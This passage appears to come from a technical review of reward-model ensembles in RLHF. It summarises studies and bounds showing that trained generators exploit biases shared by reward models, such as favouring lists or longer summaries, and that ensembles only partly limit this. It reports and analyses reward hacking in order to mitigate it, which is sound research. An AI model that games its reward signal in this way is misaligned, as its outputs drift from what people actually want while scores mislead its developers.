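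Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one on the same preference data with five different seeds. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed about optimised outputs. When choosing from 16 summaries, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different ones more than half the time. When one reward model selected an output, others built on the same pretrained model tended to overrate it too. Changing only the fine-tuning seed leaves many errors in common, because fine-tuning starts from the features learned in pretraining.

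In best-of-N summarisation with the largest reward models, outputs chosen by a single reward model beat the original generator's outputs 85.3 per cent of the time. The rate was 87.3 per cent for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90 per cent for one whose members had different pretraining. In reinforcement learning, quality declined most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members had different pretraining.

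Even these ensembles failed when every member gave higher scores to the same feature. After training for helpfulness, about half of the model's answers contained lists, compared with 8 per cent in the preference data. Training for better summaries doubled their length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves outputs far from the preference data, and that all the members then extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The earlier results of Coste and colleagues may have looked better partly because they used labels from a gold model, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences.

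Later methods mainly reduced the compute that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three separate reward models with a single model that had three output layers, and found similar gold scores. Weight-averaged reward models (WARM), also from 2024, combine several reward models into one by averaging their parameters. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) describes averaging six, as WARM's developers recommend. The merged models share their pretraining, and ensembles of this type helped less in Eisenstein's study. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM and two other robust reward models on preference data that favoured a biased type of answer. All three gave biased answers higher scores, and the bias grew faster during training with WARM than with the other two.

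Theory supports this pattern. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the resulting generator approaches the one that the true reward would produce. If the reward models share a bias, the generator instead approaches the one that the biased reward would produce.

The amount of preference data sets another limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a model in which the quality of possible answers has standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a limit $D$ on how far the generator may move, measured by KL divergence, they prove that

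$$\text{gain in quality} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1, increasing the data from 10,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the second limit by only 16 per cent. The bound holds however the comparisons are used, so in this model an ensemble trained on the same comparisons cannot exceed it. The model ignores what reward models learn in pretraining, but its formula also fitted experiments with real reward models closely.

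### How much quality selection can lose

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, bound the quality lost when an ensemble chooses among $N$ candidates by average score. The selected candidate's average score is at least as high as that of the truly best one. If its quality is lower, the difference in their averaged errors must make up for it. The loss is therefore no larger than the gap between the largest and smallest averaged errors in the pool. If the averaged errors have mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$, the expected size of each extreme is at most $\sqrt{2v\ln N}$, which gives

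$$\text{expected loss} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{2v\ln N}$$

When all members' errors have variance $\sigma^2$, $v$ is $\sigma^2$ divided by the effective number of verifiers. With $\sigma = 1$ and 32 candidates, the bound is 5.3 for one verifier and 2.4 for five with independent errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the bound is 4.1 for five verifiers and never falls below 3.7, however many verifiers are added.

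The bound shows how the possible loss grows, but it is a poor estimate of the actual loss. If quality also has a standard deviation of 1 and follows a normal distribution, picking one of 32 candidates at random loses only about 2.1. In the paper's simulations, the actual loss never exceeded 12 per cent of the bound. The quality of the selected candidate can also keep rising with $N$ while the loss relative to the best candidate grows, as happens when quality and errors are independent and both follow normal distributions. The decline in the earlier example occurs because the highest scores all belong to wrong solutions.

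Averaging verifiers' scores does not reduce a bias that all the verifiers share, and a developer cannot detect that bias from the scores alone. Suppose candidate P has a quality of 0.8 and candidate Q has 0.5, but every verifier adds 0.4 to Q because it is longer. All of them score P at 0.8 and Q at 0.9, as unbiased verifiers would if Q's quality were 0.9. Penalising disagreement does not help, because the verifiers agree. To detect the bias, a developer needs outside evidence of quality, such as an answer check. If that outside measure is noisy, its own mistakes look like errors that all the verifiers share. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures can correct for this if their errors are independent of each other and of the verifiers' errors.

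In a test on 120 GSM8K problems, five reward models chose among 32 solutions to each problem, all written by a very weak generator. The single model that was most accurate on separate problems selected a right answer for 9 problems, and the average of all five did so for 12. A perfect selector would have found 44. Taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement and weighting by error covariance each gave 13, which is not significantly different from the plain average. Compared with a typical single model, averaging all five clearly reduced how far the selected solution's score exceeded its true quality, but raised accuracy by only 2.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8). Afrin and Shihab also derived a guarantee that replaces the assumption about tails with fixed limits on the scores. With the variance estimated from 80 problems, the guarantee gave no useful limit on the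 loss, and they calculate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs of solutions.
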